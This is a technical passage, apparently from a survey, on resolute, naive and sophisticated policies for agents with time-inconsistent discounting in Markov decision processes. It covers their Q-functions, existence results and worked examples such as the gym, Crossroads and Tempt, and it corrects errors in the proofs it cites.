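One can see why by undoing changes one at a time. Suppose π is sophisticated and another policy departs from it at some of the first N steps. At its last departure, the self making the choice gains nothing, because π controls everything that follows. Earlier selves value the effect of that departure at γ^n times what the later self does, so they gain nothing from it either. Undoing it therefore makes no self worse off. The same argument then applies to the departure before it, and so on until only π is left,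 so the other policy was no better than π. (Departures after step N make almost no difference if N is large, because their rewards have almost no weight.)

The gym example shows where this argument fails under hyperbolic discounting. The sophisticated policy is to go home at both points, while the other policy is to buy the membership and exercise. Replacing exercise with going home raises the value for the self with the membership from −1 to 0, but lowers the first self's value from 1 to −1.

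If the weights are positive and depend only on delay, only exponential discounting makes the three definitions agree in every MDP. With any other discount function, an earlier and a later self rank some pair of rewards differently. In an MDP where the agent's only real choice is the later self's choice between those two rewards, a resolute policy takes the one the earlier self prefers, while naive and sophisticated policies take the one the later self prefers.

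Lattimore and Hutter prove a similar equivalence for time-consistent weights that change with age. Under these weights, the best plan, naive choice and sophisticated choice all have the same value for every self. But the agent may still need to know the current time step. With a fixed deadline, for example, it should start a ten-step project when it has twenty steps left but not when it has five.

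### The same policies under other names

Lattimore and Hutter call the naive policy a "mixed policy" because it takes each action from the best policy of a different self. "Mixed" does not mean randomized here, since all their policies are deterministic. Their subgame-perfect equilibrium policy corresponds to the sophisticated policy. They have no name for the resolute policy, which is the optimal policy for the first self's weights.

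Control theorists study the same three ways of choosing, often for investors or firms that can act at any moment. *Who Are I* (2021) distinguishes a "pre-committer", who follows the resolute policy, from a naive agent and an agent that follows an "intra-personal equilibrium". *Naive Markowitz Policies* (2022) describes how to construct a naive policy from precommitted ones in discrete time. The agent finds the best precommitted policy, follows it for one step, then finds the best one again from there, and the naive policy is the sequence of these steps. The paper adds that this policy may not be optimal in any sense.

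This construction is harder in continuous time. According to *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025), a naive controller would have to revise its action at every instant, which is practically impossible. An equilibrium also needs a different definition, because a self that acts only for an instant has no effect on the total. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) therefore gives each self control for a short interval and takes the limit as the interval shrinks. MDPs avoid both problems. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) tests a policy by comparing it with one that acts differently at the first step and then follows the original policy, which is essentially Skalse and Abate's test for sophistication.

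### What the definitions leave out

Control theorists expect an explanation of how an agent keeps to a precommitted strategy. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) says that a shareholder needs self-control or a commitment device to do so. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* makes the stronger claim that a non-equilibrium strategy cannot be carried out unless the first decision-maker can commit its successors. McClennen would reject this, since he thinks a rational agent can carry out a plan without being bound to it.

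Skalse and Abate's definition is compatible with either view. A policy only specifies which action follows each history, so agents that exercise because of a contract, out of habit or by an act of will can all follow the same resolute policy. Gustafsson's test for resolute choice depends on what the agent would have done without its plan, which the policy doesn't specify. The definition also omits McClennen's restriction to plans that both selves can defend. An agent with a resolute policy exercises at the original gym even though the self with the membership would rather the agent had never joined.

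The policy also doesn't show whether the agent foresaw its change of preference. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) treats a precommitted agent as a sophisticated agent that can commit, so the agent solves the problem once at the start and keeps to the solution. But a program that didn't foresee the change would follow the same policy if it stored its first plan and never reconsidered.

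The definition requires more than keeping to a plan, because it applies the first self's weights even after the agent has departed from the plan. Suppose the gym membership costs 3 instead of 1. Buying it and exercising is then worth −3 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 at the start, so a resolute agent plans to go home at once. But if it buys the membership by mistake, its policy must be to exercise, because the remaining effort and enjoyment are worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 by the first self's weights. A policy that only had to be best from the start could specify any action after such a mistake. Applying the first self's weights here resembles Piper's view that a person can be guided by a resolution that she would have made.

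The results are stranger with a fixed window. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which counts only the present step and the next one, initially plans to cash in at the second step for 2/3. If it misses that chance, its first self gives every later payment zero weight, so any behaviour from then on counts as resolute, including never cashing in.

The definition of a naive policy leaves out the agent's false belief. An agent that expected to carry out its plan would behave the same way as one that knew it wouldn't but ignored this when choosing. The three definitions also have no counterpart to partial naivety, in which the agent's forecast is neither the plan it likes best nor what it will do.

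### A choice that depends on the clock

Skalse and Abate's Delay example shows that a resolute agent may need to act differently in the same state at different times. In one state, the agent chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. Some runs start in this state, and others reach it after two steps without reward. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

If the run starts at the choice, the first self compares 2 with 3/2 = 1.5 and takes the 2. If the run starts two steps earlier, the first self compares 2/3, or about 0.67, with 3/4 = 0.75, so it wants the agent to wait for the 3. A resolute policy must therefore take the 2 if it reaches the choice at time 0 and wait if it reaches the choice at time 2, which no stationary policy can do.

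Naive and sophisticated agents restart discounting when they reach the choice, so they take the 2 in either case. They behave identically here because they have no earlier decision that foresight could affect. If a run that starts two steps earlier also offers 0.7 at once for leaving, the three policies differ:

- A resolute agent continues and waits for the 3, which its first self values at 0.75.
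- A naive agent continues because it expects to get the 3, but it takes the 2, which its first self values at about 0.67.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 2, so it accepts the 0.7.

A resolute agent needs to know only the present state, which determines what can happen next, and the time, which determines the first self's weights. If the modeller adds a clock to the state, the resolute policy becomes stationary. But the clock measures time since the start of the run, so the policy depends on when the modeller says the run began. For a person, the run should presumably start when she adopts her plan, and a long record of her behaviour may not show when that was.

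The resolute agent also becomes more patient as the run goes on. If the same choice could arise at other times, the first self would value its options as follows.

| Time of the choice | 2 now | 3 one step later | Resolute action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | Take the 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | Wait for the 3 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | Wait for the 3 |

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for MDPs that are sure to end. If one policy has a higher expected undiscounted total reward than another, it also has a higher value under hyperbolic discounting, provided that the discounting starts from a late enough step. Late in a long run, a resolute hyperbolic discounter therefore chooses almost as if it did not discount. It still uses the first self's weights, which are almost equal for any two neighbouring dates in the distant future.

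With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the extra factor β affects a resolute agent's choice only at time 0, when it compares present and future rewards. From time 1 on, every reward carries the same β, so the agent chooses like an exponential discounter with discount factor δ.

### Q-functions for resolute and naive policies

In an ordinary MDP, the Q-function of an optimal policy gives the value of each action in each state, and a policy is optimal if it takes only actions with the highest value. Skalse and Abate define counterparts for resolute and naive policies. Let R be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. Then

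Q_R(s, t, a) = E[d(t)·R + the highest possible V_{t+1} from s′]

Q_N(s, a) = E[R + the highest possible V_1 from s′].

The resolute Q-function Q_R uses the first self's weights, so it depends on the time. The naive Q-function Q_N treats the present as time 0, so it equals Q_R(s, 0, a). Skalse and Abate's printed formula for Q_R omits the factor d(t), but their results require it. Without this factor, a resolute agent at time 2 in Delay would compare 2 with 0.75 and take the 2.

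Each function is unique, because any plans that tie for the highest value share that value. A policy is resolute exactly when it takes only actions that maximise Q_R, and naive exactly when it takes only actions that maximise Q_N. An agent can therefore choose at random between two resolute policies at every step and still be resolute. The same is true of naive policies.

However, Q_N may not be the Q-function of the policy the agent will follow. Q_N is the value that a naive agent expects, which can be higher than the value it gets. In Delay, two steps before the choice, Q_N is 0.75 because the agent expects to wait for the 3, but it will take the 2, which is worth only 0.67 from there.

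### A tie that matters to an earlier self

Sophisticated policies don't always have a single Q-function. Skalse and Abate's Crossroads example again uses hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. At the start, the agent can leave with a reward of 1/2 or go on for no immediate reward. If it goes on, it chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later.

The later self is indifferent, because the delayed 2 is worth 2/2 = 1 to it. The first self isn't. It values the 1 at 1/2 and the 2 at 2/3. If the later self takes the 1 with probability p, going on is worth

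p·(1/2) + (1 − p)·(2/3)

to the first self. This is more than the 1/2 for leaving unless p is exactly 1.

Under one sophisticated policy, the agent goes on and waits for the 2. Under another, it leaves at once, but would take the 1 if it had gone on. Leaving is consistent with this second policy because leaving and going on are both worth 1/2 to the first self. Under the first policy, going on is worth 2/3 to the first self, so the two policies have different Q-functions.

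If the agent averages the two policies by tossing a fair coin at each decision, the later self still has no reason to object, because it is indifferent. But going on is now worth 7/12, or about 0.58, to the first self, and half of the time it still leaves, which is worth only 1/2. The averaged policy is therefore not sophisticated. A policy is sophisticated here only if it always goes on or would always take the 1.

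An exponential discounter could not have this problem. It would be indifferent at the later decision only if γ = 1/2, and then its first self would also be indifferent, valuing both options at 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter give a general condition. If policies that are equally good for one self are always equally good for every other self, then each self values all equilibrium policies equally.

### Equal chances at ties

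Skalse and Abate need a single Q-function for sophisticated agents because they want to infer from an agent's behaviour what it values. They call a sophisticated policy "canonical" if it is stationary and chooses with equal probability among the actions that tie for best. A bounded episodic MDP has exactly one such policy. Backward induction finds it by fixing the action probabilities in the last states first, then using them to evaluate actions in earlier states. The sophisticated Q-function, Q_S, is the Q-function of this policy.

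In Crossroads, the canonical agent would take the 1 or wait for the 2 with equal probability, so going on is worth 7/12 and the first self goes on. However, Q_S doesn't identify all the sophisticated policies. The policy that leaves at once is also sophisticated, although leaving has a lower Q_S than going on.

A policy can also maximise Q_S everywhere without being sophisticated. If the reward for leaving is 0.6 instead of 1/2, the canonical agent leaves, because 0.6 is more than 7/12. A policy that leaves, but would wait for the reward of 2 if it had gone on, maximises Q_S with each action. But given that it would wait, going on is worth 2/3, so it should not leave.

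If the first self has no idea how its successor will break a tie, equal chances are a reasonable forecast. Strotz's consistent planning suggests letting the earlier self choose instead. This works in Crossroads, where the agent would wait for the 2, but when there are several earlier selves, they may disagree. Suppose an option gives a reward of −5.5 now, 31 at the next step and −30 at the step after that. The self that faces it values it at −5.5 + 31/2 − 30/3 = 0, so it is indifferent between accepting and refusing. The self one step earlier values the option at 1/12 and wants it accepted, while the self two steps earlier values it at −1/12 and wants it refused. Assuming equal chances at least avoids having to decide which earlier self's preference to follow.

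The rule depends on how the modeller lists the actions, though. Skalse and Abate assume that every state has the same set of actions. If a state offers fewer, they treat the missing actions as copies of a default action available there. Suppose that leaving Crossroads gives a reward of 0.6 and that the modeller adds a third action for use elsewhere in the MDP. At the later decision, this action becomes a copy of either taking the 1 or waiting for the 2, and the copied choice then has a 2/3 chance instead of 1/2. If the new action copies waiting, going on is worth 11/18, or about 0.61, and the canonical agent goes on. If it copies taking the 1, going on is worth 5/9, or about 0.56, and the agent leaves. The agent has no new option at Crossroads in either case. The resolute and naive Q-functions don't have this defect, because a copy of an action cannot change the highest value.

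Equal chances are therefore a convention that sophistication does not require. In bounded episodic MDPs the convention usually does little harm, because the sophisticated policy is unique unless some values are exactly equal. It matters more when rewards are round numbers, as in Crossroads, because ties are then more likely. A tiny change to those rewards also has a large effect. If the delayed reward were slightly above 2, the later self would wait for it, and going on would be worth about 2/3 to the first self. If it were slightly below 2, the later self would take the 1, and going on would be worth 1/2.

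When a problem has no last step, the convention may not single out one policy. *Me, myself and I* (2020) cites a result by Vieille and Weibull that infinite-horizon problems with non-exponential discounting usually have several solutions with different payoffs. This can happen even without ties. Lattimore and Hutter's agent that counts only the present step and the next one has two sophisticated policies, stopping at every odd step or at every even step. Under either policy, each self strictly prefers its own action, so there are no ties to break and both policies are canonical.

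## Whether such policies exist in every Markov decision process

The three definitions compare policies by their values, so they are useful only if those values exist and some policy satisfies each definition. Neither is guaranteed in an MDP that can run forever. A hyperbolic discounter may face several plans of infinite value. Even if all values are finite, there may be no best plan, or no simple way for the selves to respond to one another.

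### Values that diverge

Because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, a reward of 1 at every step has infinite value, although with k = 1 the sum passes 10 only after about 12,000 steps. A plan that begins with a thousand steps of punishment and gives a reward of 1 at every step after that also has infinite value, so both plans count as best. Other reward streams have no defined value. Suppose the reward is 1 for one step, −1 for the next two, and 1 for the next four, with each block twice as long as the last and the sign alternating. With k = 1, every block moves the running total by at least 0.69, so the total never converges.

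Skalse and Abate prove that if the weights add up to infinity and some policy has a positive chance of never reaching a terminal state, then some reward function gives that policy infinite value. One such reward function gives a reward of 1 at every step.

One remedy is to use weights with a finite sum. Exponential discounting with γ below 1, quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ below 1 and a fixed window all have one. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the hyperbolic weights to a power slightly above 1. With a power of 1.1 and k = 1, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth about 10.6, and the agent's preferences can still reverse.

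The other remedy is to keep hyperbolic discounting and require every run to end. In a bounded episodic MDP, every policy reaches the terminal state within a fixed number of steps, so each value is a finite sum. In an unbounded episodic MDP, every policy reaches the terminal state with probability 1, but a run can be arbitrarily long. For example, an agent might toss a coin at every step and stop at the first head. Skalse and Abate show that every policy in a finite MDP terminates with probability 1 exactly when, for some number n and some probability p > 0, every policy has at least probability p of terminating within n steps from any state. The probability that a run lasts more than kn steps is then at most (1 − p)^k. If every reward has absolute value at most m, every value has absolute value at most mn/p. In the coin example, n = 1 and p = 1/2, so the bound is 2m.

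Finite values do not guarantee a best plan. Suppose that an agent in the earlier chain, where stopping at step t pays t/(t+1), does not discount. Every plan is worth less than 1, and for any plan that stops, stopping one step later is better. No plan is best, so the agent has no resolute or naive policy. It has no sophisticated policy either. Under such a policy, each self would get at least the next self's stopping payment by waiting. That payment is larger than its own, so no self would stop. But if no self ever stops, waiting is worth nothing, and every self should stop.

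This example also exposes a gap in Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorems. Lattimore and Hutter assume that, for each policy, the expected value still to come shrinks to zero over time. The chain without discounting meets this condition, because a policy that has stopped has nothing left to collect, and a policy that never stops never collects anything. But their proofs need the stronger condition that the remaining value shrinks at the same rate for all policies. Summable weights with bounded rewards ensure this, as does certain termination in a finite MDP, so the theorems hold under either remedy.

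### Resolute and naive policies

Under either remedy, a best plan exists because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. Value is continuous because what happens after a late step contributes almost nothing, so two policies that agree for a long time have nearly equal values. The set of policies is compact, meaning that any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy.

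Skalse and Abate's proof of compactness contains a mistake. They define the distance between two policies as e^(−t), where t is the length of the shortest history after which the policies differ. They then argue that, for any distance, there is a finite set of policies such that every policy is within that distance of some member of the set. The set they use contains every policy that always takes the same action after a certain time, whatever it does before then. This set is finite if policies must be deterministic, but infinite if they can randomise, because a policy could take a given action at the first step with probability 0.5, 0.51 or any other number between 0 and 1. Any two policies that differ in this probability are the greatest possible distance apart, so no finite set can include a policy close to each of them.

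The theorems still hold, because the lemma is easy to repair. One repair is to prove it only for deterministic policies, as Lattimore and Hutter do, where the count is finite. This is enough for finding a best plan. A randomised policy is equivalent to tossing all the coins at the start and then following a deterministic policy, so its value is an average of the values of deterministic policies and cannot exceed the largest of them. The other repair is to use the product topology, which treats two policies as close if they assign nearly the same probabilities to actions after every short history. Randomised policies then form a compact set, and value is still continuous.

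The same repairs also work for the claim about n and p, which Skalse and Abate derive from the same lemma. The proof requires a policy with the lowest chance of ending within n steps. Such a policy exists because a finite MDP allows only finitely many deterministic ways of acting for n steps.

When best plans exist, the Q-functions Q_R and Q_N also exist, and they give a resolute and a naive policy respectively. If several actions tie, the agent can always pick the same one, so both policies can be deterministic. The naive policy can also be stationary, but the resolute policy may have to depend on the time step, as in Delay.

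Resolute policies need the remedies for a second reason. An agent that does not discount and can collect a reward of 1 whenever it likes loses nothing by waiting one more step. It could therefore wait forever and never collect, even though every action it took was part of some best plan. This cannot happen when late rewards contribute almost nothing to any policy's value. The definition of a naive policy allows endless waiting, because it concerns only the first action of a best plan. The agent with a short window that never cashes in, for example, is following a well-defined naive policy.

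### Sophisticated policies with a last step

In a bounded episodic MDP, backward induction always succeeds. To prove this, Skalse and Abate group the states by the largest number of steps that can remain, so that every action leads to a state in a lower group or ends the run.

The method works because no state can occur twice in a run, so the agent's choice in a state never affects the forecast on which that choice is based. The resulting policy is deterministic if the agent breaks ties in a fixed way, and stationary because what can still happen depends only on the current state.

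### Why randomisation can be necessary

If states can recur, an agent's forecast of its own behavior includes what it will do if it returns to its current state. Suppose an agent counts only rewards at the present step and the next one, and can either accept a reward of 1, which ends the run, or wait. If it waits, it has a 40% chance of receiving 2 at the next step, which also ends the run. Otherwise it faces the same choice again. The run ends with probability 1 whatever the agent does.

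If the agent would always accept, waiting once is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, so it should wait. If it would always wait, waiting is worth only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, because anything later falls outside its window, so it should accept. Therefore, neither stationary deterministic policy is sophisticated. If the agent accepts with probability p at each step, waiting is worth 0.8 + 0.6p. This equals 1, the value of accepting, when p is 1/3, so an agent that accepts a third of the time has no reason to change its action.

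Skalse and Abate prove that every unbounded episodic MDP has a stationary sophisticated policy, provided that the policy may be randomised. For any stationary policy π, they consider its local improvements, which are the stationary policies that take only actions that would be best if π controlled everything afterwards. A sophisticated policy is one of its own local improvements. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a policy exists if three conditions hold:

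- The set of policies is compact and convex, so that it contains every average of two of its members. A stationary policy is a finite list of probabilities, which makes this easy to check.
- Each policy's local improvements form a non-empty, closed and convex set. This holds because an agent that chooses at random among tied best actions is still taking only best actions.
- If a sequence of policies converges, and local improvements of them converge too, the second limit is a local improvement of the first. This follows from the continuity of the Q-function.

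Deterministic policies fail the first condition, because halfway between "accept" and "wait" is a coin toss, which is not deterministic. In the example, the improvement is to accept for sure if p is below 1/3 and to wait for sure if p is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, every probability is an improvement, including 1/3. If the weights are summable, the same argument works in a finite MDP that never ends.

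Under exponential discounting, randomisation is never needed because, as *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* points out, a deterministic policy can always achieve the optimal value.

An indifferent self has no reason to accept a third of the time instead of half the time. It has to do so only because its predecessor would otherwise not be indifferent. Economists sometimes avoid this difficulty by adding small random changes in taste. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) reports a finding by Peeters that, with finitely many states, stationary strategies may have to be randomised. It then proves that a stationary equilibrium always exists in its own model, where a quasi-hyperbolic agent's utility from each action includes an independent random shock. The agent does not randomise once it sees its shock, but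 an earlier self, which cannot foresee the shock, can predict only the probability of each choice. If the offer of 1 varied very slightly from step to step, the agent could accept roughly the best third of the offers without randomising.

*The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (2017) gives another two-state example, in which an agent decides when to stop and has no equilibrium if its discount weights fall fast enough. An equilibrium there is a fixed set of states in which the agent stops, so it is stationary and deterministic by definition. The paper guarantees an equilibrium by requiring a kind of decreasing impatience, which hyperbolic discounters show but an agent with a fixed window does not. This result applies to agents that are rewarded only when they stop. With rewards along the way, even a hyperbolic discounter may have no stationary deterministic equilibrium.

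### Tempt

Skalse and Abate show this with an MDP they call Tempt, in which the agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. The agent makes its only real choice in the starting state. If it goes up, it receives 1 immediately, and two steps later it either returns to the same choice, with probability 0.99, or the run ends. If it goes down, it enters a corridor and receives 100 after 29 steps, which has a discounted value of 100/30, or about 3.333. The 1% chance of ending makes Tempt an unbounded episodic MDP.

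They claim that every sophisticated policy in Tempt is randomised, and their proof distinguishes two cases. If the agent always goes up, going up is worth about 3.008, so it should go down. If there is a history after which the agent goes down, they value going up at that point at about 4.125, so it should go up. (The correct figure is 1 + 0.99 × 100/32, or about 4.094, because theirs leaves out the chance that the run ends first. This does not affect the comparison.)

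However, the second case assumes that an agent that went up now would go down at the very next visit. That is true of a stationary policy, but not of one that counts visits. If the agent goes up now and will next go down m visits later, going up is worth

1 + 0.99/3 + 0.99²/5 + ... + 0.99^(m−1)/(2m−1) + 0.99^m × 100/(30+2m).

| Visits until the agent next goes down | Value of going up now | Best action now |
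|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.094 | Up |
| 3 | 4.221 | Up |
| 10 | 3.904 | Up |
| 33 | 3.338 | Up |
| 34 | 3.326 | Down |
| Never | 3.008 | Down |

The value rises until m is 3 and then falls, dropping below 3.333 between m = 33 and m = 34. An agent that goes down at every 34th visit is therefore sophisticated, although it never randomises. At a 34th visit, going up would mean waiting another 34 visits, so the agent prefers to go down. At any other visit, it is due to go down within 33 visits, so it prefers to go up. Going down ends the agent's visits, so it goes down at most once. The later dates on the schedule matter only because they determine what the agent expects to happen if it goes up when it is due to go down.

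No other interval works. If the dates were closer together, the agent would prefer to go up on each of them. If they were further apart, it would prefer to go down at some visit in between. But the first date can be any of the first 34 visits, which gives 34 sophisticated policies that depend only on the number of visits. Tempt therefore rules out only sophisticated policies that are both stationary and deterministic.

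This decision process does have a stationary sophisticated policy, under which the agent goes down with probability of about 1.3% at each visit. The agent then reaches the corridor in about 57% of runs, and the other runs end before it gets there.

The naive and resolute policies are deterministic, as they must be. On every visit, the best plan is to go up three times and then down, which is worth 4.221. A resolute agent follows the plan it makes on its first visit. A naive agent replans each time, so it always goes up and gets only 3.008 by its first self's weights, less than if it had gone down at the start.

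### A limit of finite games

A theorem by Lattimore and Hutter implies that Tempt has a deterministic sophisticated policy. They prove that such a policy, which may depend on the whole history, exists in any environment that meets their assumptions, which include finitely many actions and bounded rewards.

The proof first cuts the run off at some step by setting all later rewards to zero. The shortened game has a last step, so backward induction finds a deterministic equilibrium. Moving the cutoff later and later gives an infinite sequence of policies. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a policy that agrees with the finite solutions on longer and longer histories. If a self could gain by changing its action under this limiting policy, by continuity it could also gain in a game with a late enough cutoff. But the solutions of the finite games allow no such gain, so the limiting policy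 is an equilibrium too.

Tempt shows why the proof needs a subsequence. Shortly before the cutoff, the reward of 100 would arrive too late to count, so the agent goes up. It goes down at the last visit from which the reward would arrive in time, and at every 34th visit counting back from there. Moving the cutoff one visit later also moves each of these downward choices one visit later, so the solutions cycle through 34 schedules without converging. Every 34th solution has the same schedule, which is also an equilibrium of the endless game.

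The agent with the offer of 1 likewise accepts at the last step before the cutoff, waits at the step before that, and alternates back to the start. Moving the cutoff by one step swaps the steps at which it accepts and waits. For the agent with the one-step window in the original chain, cutoffs at odd steps lead to the equilibrium in which it stops at every odd step, and cutoffs at even steps lead to the one in which it stops at every even step.

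For a finite MDP, the proof gives a stronger result than the theorem states. Backward induction in the shortened game uses only the state and the time, so the limiting policy depends only on these. A sophisticated agent that knows the time therefore never needs to randomise. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) says that a pure equilibrium may not exist even with finitely many states. The two claims are compatible because the result it cites, from *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, is about policies that depend on the state alone.

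### Choosing among equilibria

When an MDP has several equilibria, knowing that an agent is sophisticated is not enough to predict what it will do. Tempt's 34 schedules are worth between 3.333 and 4.221 to the first self. In the best one for that self, the agent goes down at the fourth visit, as a resolute agent does. The fourth self needs no resolve to follow this plan, because it expects that if it went up, the next chance to go down would be 34 visits away, which makes going down slightly better.

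The selves probably could not rely on this schedule. At the fifth visit, the agent is in the same position as at the first, and would like to start a new schedule with a date three visits away. If the fourth self expects this, it prefers to go up. If every self reasons this way, the agent always goes up and does as badly as a naive agent. Subgame perfection does not rule out such revisions, because it only covers changes by one self at a time.

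Requiring the policy to be stationary removes the dependence on a schedule, but in Tempt the first self does worse under the stationary policy than under 33 of the 34 schedules. Every self that faces the choice under the stationary policy is indifferent, so going up is worth the same 3.333 as going down.

Lattimore and Hutter write that the equilibrium is unique if no self values any two policies equally. This is roughly correct for games with a last step, where backward induction then leaves no choice, but not for endless games. In Tempt, no self is indifferent between going down at two different visits, yet there are 34 deterministic equilibria. Lattimore and Hutter are surprised that theorists have paid so little attention to how players would choose an equilibrium, and they count the problem as a reason to avoid time-inconsistent discounting altogether. That advice is useful for designing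 an agent but not for modelling people, and by Vieille and Weibull's result a modeller will usually face several equilibria in endless problems.

### Infinitely many actions or states

With infinitely many actions, even a two-step game can lack an equilibrium if an indifferent self breaks the tie the wrong way. Suppose the first self decides how much of its wealth, x, to leave to its successor. The successor invests the money if x is below 1/2, spends it if x is above 1/2, and is indifferent at exactly 1/2. The first self gains x if its successor invests and nothing otherwise. If the successor would invest when indifferent, leaving exactly 1/2 is best. If it would spend, the first self has no best choice, because 0.499 is better than 0.49, 0.4999 is better still, and so on.

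Economists studied this kind of problem long before computer scientists did. In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari examined whether a consistent course of action exists when tastes change, and *Me, myself and I* credits Steven Goldman's 1980 paper with one of the first existence proofs under quite general conditions. Christopher Harris and David Laibson's 2001 model gives quasi-hyperbolic savers a random income. This randomness smooths out jumps like the one at 1/2, because the first self cannot set exactly how much its successor will have.

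Later proofs smooth the problem differently. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* considers finitely many states, a continuum of actions and any summable discount function. It adds to the agent's reward a small number λ times the entropy of its choice, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. Each self then has a single best response, in which an action's probability density is proportional to e^(value/λ). This response changes continuously with the forecast, so a simpler fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's, proves that an equilibrium exists. As λ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original problem.

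The limit is stationary but may be randomised. Earlier proofs for continuous state spaces mostly concerned deterministic equilibria, and required a particular discount function and restrictive assumptions about rewards and transitions. Anna Jaśkiewicz and Andrzej Nowak allowed randomised policies in a general state space, but their argument depends on quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

Cao and Wang extend the entropy method to countably many states and unbounded rewards. Besides summable weights, they need two main assumptions. The first is that rewards grow no faster than some function w of the state. The second is that the process tends to return from extreme states. More precisely, whatever the agent does, the expected value of w at the next step must be at most γw + b, where γ is below 1 and b is a constant. A queue that tends to shrink when it is long could satisfy the second assumption,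 but wealth that can grow by a constant percentage forever would violate it if w were proportional to wealth. The equilibrium policy may be randomised and may depend on time as well as the state.

Cao and Wang also show that, if discounting is strong enough, the equilibrium with the entropy bonus is unique within the class of value functions they consider. A smaller bonus requires stronger discounting, so their result does not single out one equilibrium of the original problem.

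### Continuous time

In continuous time, infinitely many selves act within any interval, so there is no next self from which to work backwards. Marín-Solano and Navas divide time into short periods, write down the recursion for a sophisticated agent, and let the periods shrink to zero. They warn that this last step is not rigorous, so they use a different method to prove a theorem about the resulting equation. Proofs of this type show that a suitable solution of the equation gives an equilibrium, but they do not show that the equation has a solution.

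For some consumers, the problem reduces to finding a single number. *Being serious about non-commitment* looks for an equilibrium in which the consumer always spends at the same rate λ in proportion to her wealth. Suppose she earns no interest, discounts at 5% a year, and gives everything more than a year away an extra cut of 30%. If her dislike of uneven consumption, θ, is 1/2, the equilibrium condition is

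1/2 − 0.3·e^(−(0.05 + λ/2)) − 0.05/λ = 0.

As λ rises from zero, the left side increases from minus infinity towards 1/2, so it crosses zero exactly once, at λ ≈ 0.206. She spends at a yearly rate of about 21% of her wealth, compared with 10% if she applied no extra cut. This proves that such a policy exists, but proves it unique only among policies with a constant rate.

More general problems need stronger assumptions. *Me, myself and I* proves that a unique equilibrium exists over a fixed finite period when the agent can influence the average direction of a random process but not its volatility. Under the same restriction but over an infinite horizon, *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* (2026) uses the entropy method to find a randomised equilibrium, which avoids the usual equation, for which it is very hard to prove that solutions exist. For problems with finitely many states, *Relaxed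 Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* also proves that randomised equilibria converge as the time step shrinks, which justifies the passage from discrete to continuous time. A general existence theorem for deterministic equilibria is unlikely, at least for stopping problems, since *Me, myself and I* cites an example by Tan, Wei and Zhou in which no equilibrium stopping plan exists.

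The following table lists the forms of policy that these results guarantee in discrete time. "Finite" means finitely many states and actions.

| Policy | Class of MDP | Form guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Finite, and either episodic (bounded or unbounded) or endless with summable weights | Deterministic, using the state and the time |
| Naive | Same as for resolute | Deterministic and stationary |
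| Sophisticated | Finite, bounded episodic | Deterministic and stationary |
| Sophisticated | Finite, and either unbounded episodic or endless with summable weights | Stationary but possibly randomised; also deterministic, using the state and the time |
| Sophisticated | Countably many states, summable weights, Cao and Wang's growth conditions | Possibly randomised, using the state and the time |
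| Any of the three | Endless, with weights that add up to infinity | None without further restrictions on rewards |

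## Computing and learning the three kinds of policy

Standard MDP algorithms save computation by storing one value for each state. An agent with time-inconsistent preferences generally needs more than one, because its selves at different times value the same future differently.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

Under exponential discounting, the highest value obtainable from a state s satisfies the Bellman equation:

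V(s) = the maximum over actions a of E[R + γ·V(s′)].

As before, R is the reward and s′ the next state. An algorithm can therefore compute a state's value from the values of the states that follow it. With a general discount function, the value of a stationary policy π satisfies a different equation:

V_0(π, s) = E[R + V_1(π, s′)].

V_1 shifts all the discount weights by one step, and it is always the same multiple of V_0 only under exponential discounting. In the gym example, the self with the membership values the plan to exercise at V_0 = −1. The first self values the same plan at V_1 = −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, and multiplying −1 by a discount factor cannot give 2. Skalse and Abate note that the naive and sophisticated Q-functions therefore have no local recursive equation in general.

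Policy iteration has a related problem. Under exponential discounting, changing an action to a better one never lowers the value of any state, but this can fail when preferences are time-inconsistent. In the gym example, switching from exercise to going home benefits the self with the membership but harms the first self. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, cite a 1982 counterexample by Sobel for preferences that involve variance, in which one policy is at least as good as another from every state but worse when the same first step precedes both.

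Policy iteration still finds a sophisticated policy if every run has a last step and the algorithm breaks ties consistently, because the last choices stop changing first, then the ones before them. Without a last step, the algorithm may never settle on a policy. For the agent that could accept a reward of 1 or wait for a chance at a reward of 2, it would alternate forever between always accepting and always waiting.

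### Resolute and naive policies from one table

Adding a clock to the state solves the problem for a resolute agent. Let W(s, t) be the highest value obtainable from state s at time t, by the first self's weights. Then

W(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of E[d(t)·R + W(s′, t+1)].

This is an ordinary Bellman equation in which rewards shrink as the time step increases, with no further discounting. If the horizon is finite, one backward pass solves it. Part of the resulting table for the gym is shown below.

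| State | Clock at 0 | Clock at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without membership | Buy, worth 1 | Buy, worth 1.67 |
| With membership | Go home, worth 0 | Exercise, worth 2 |

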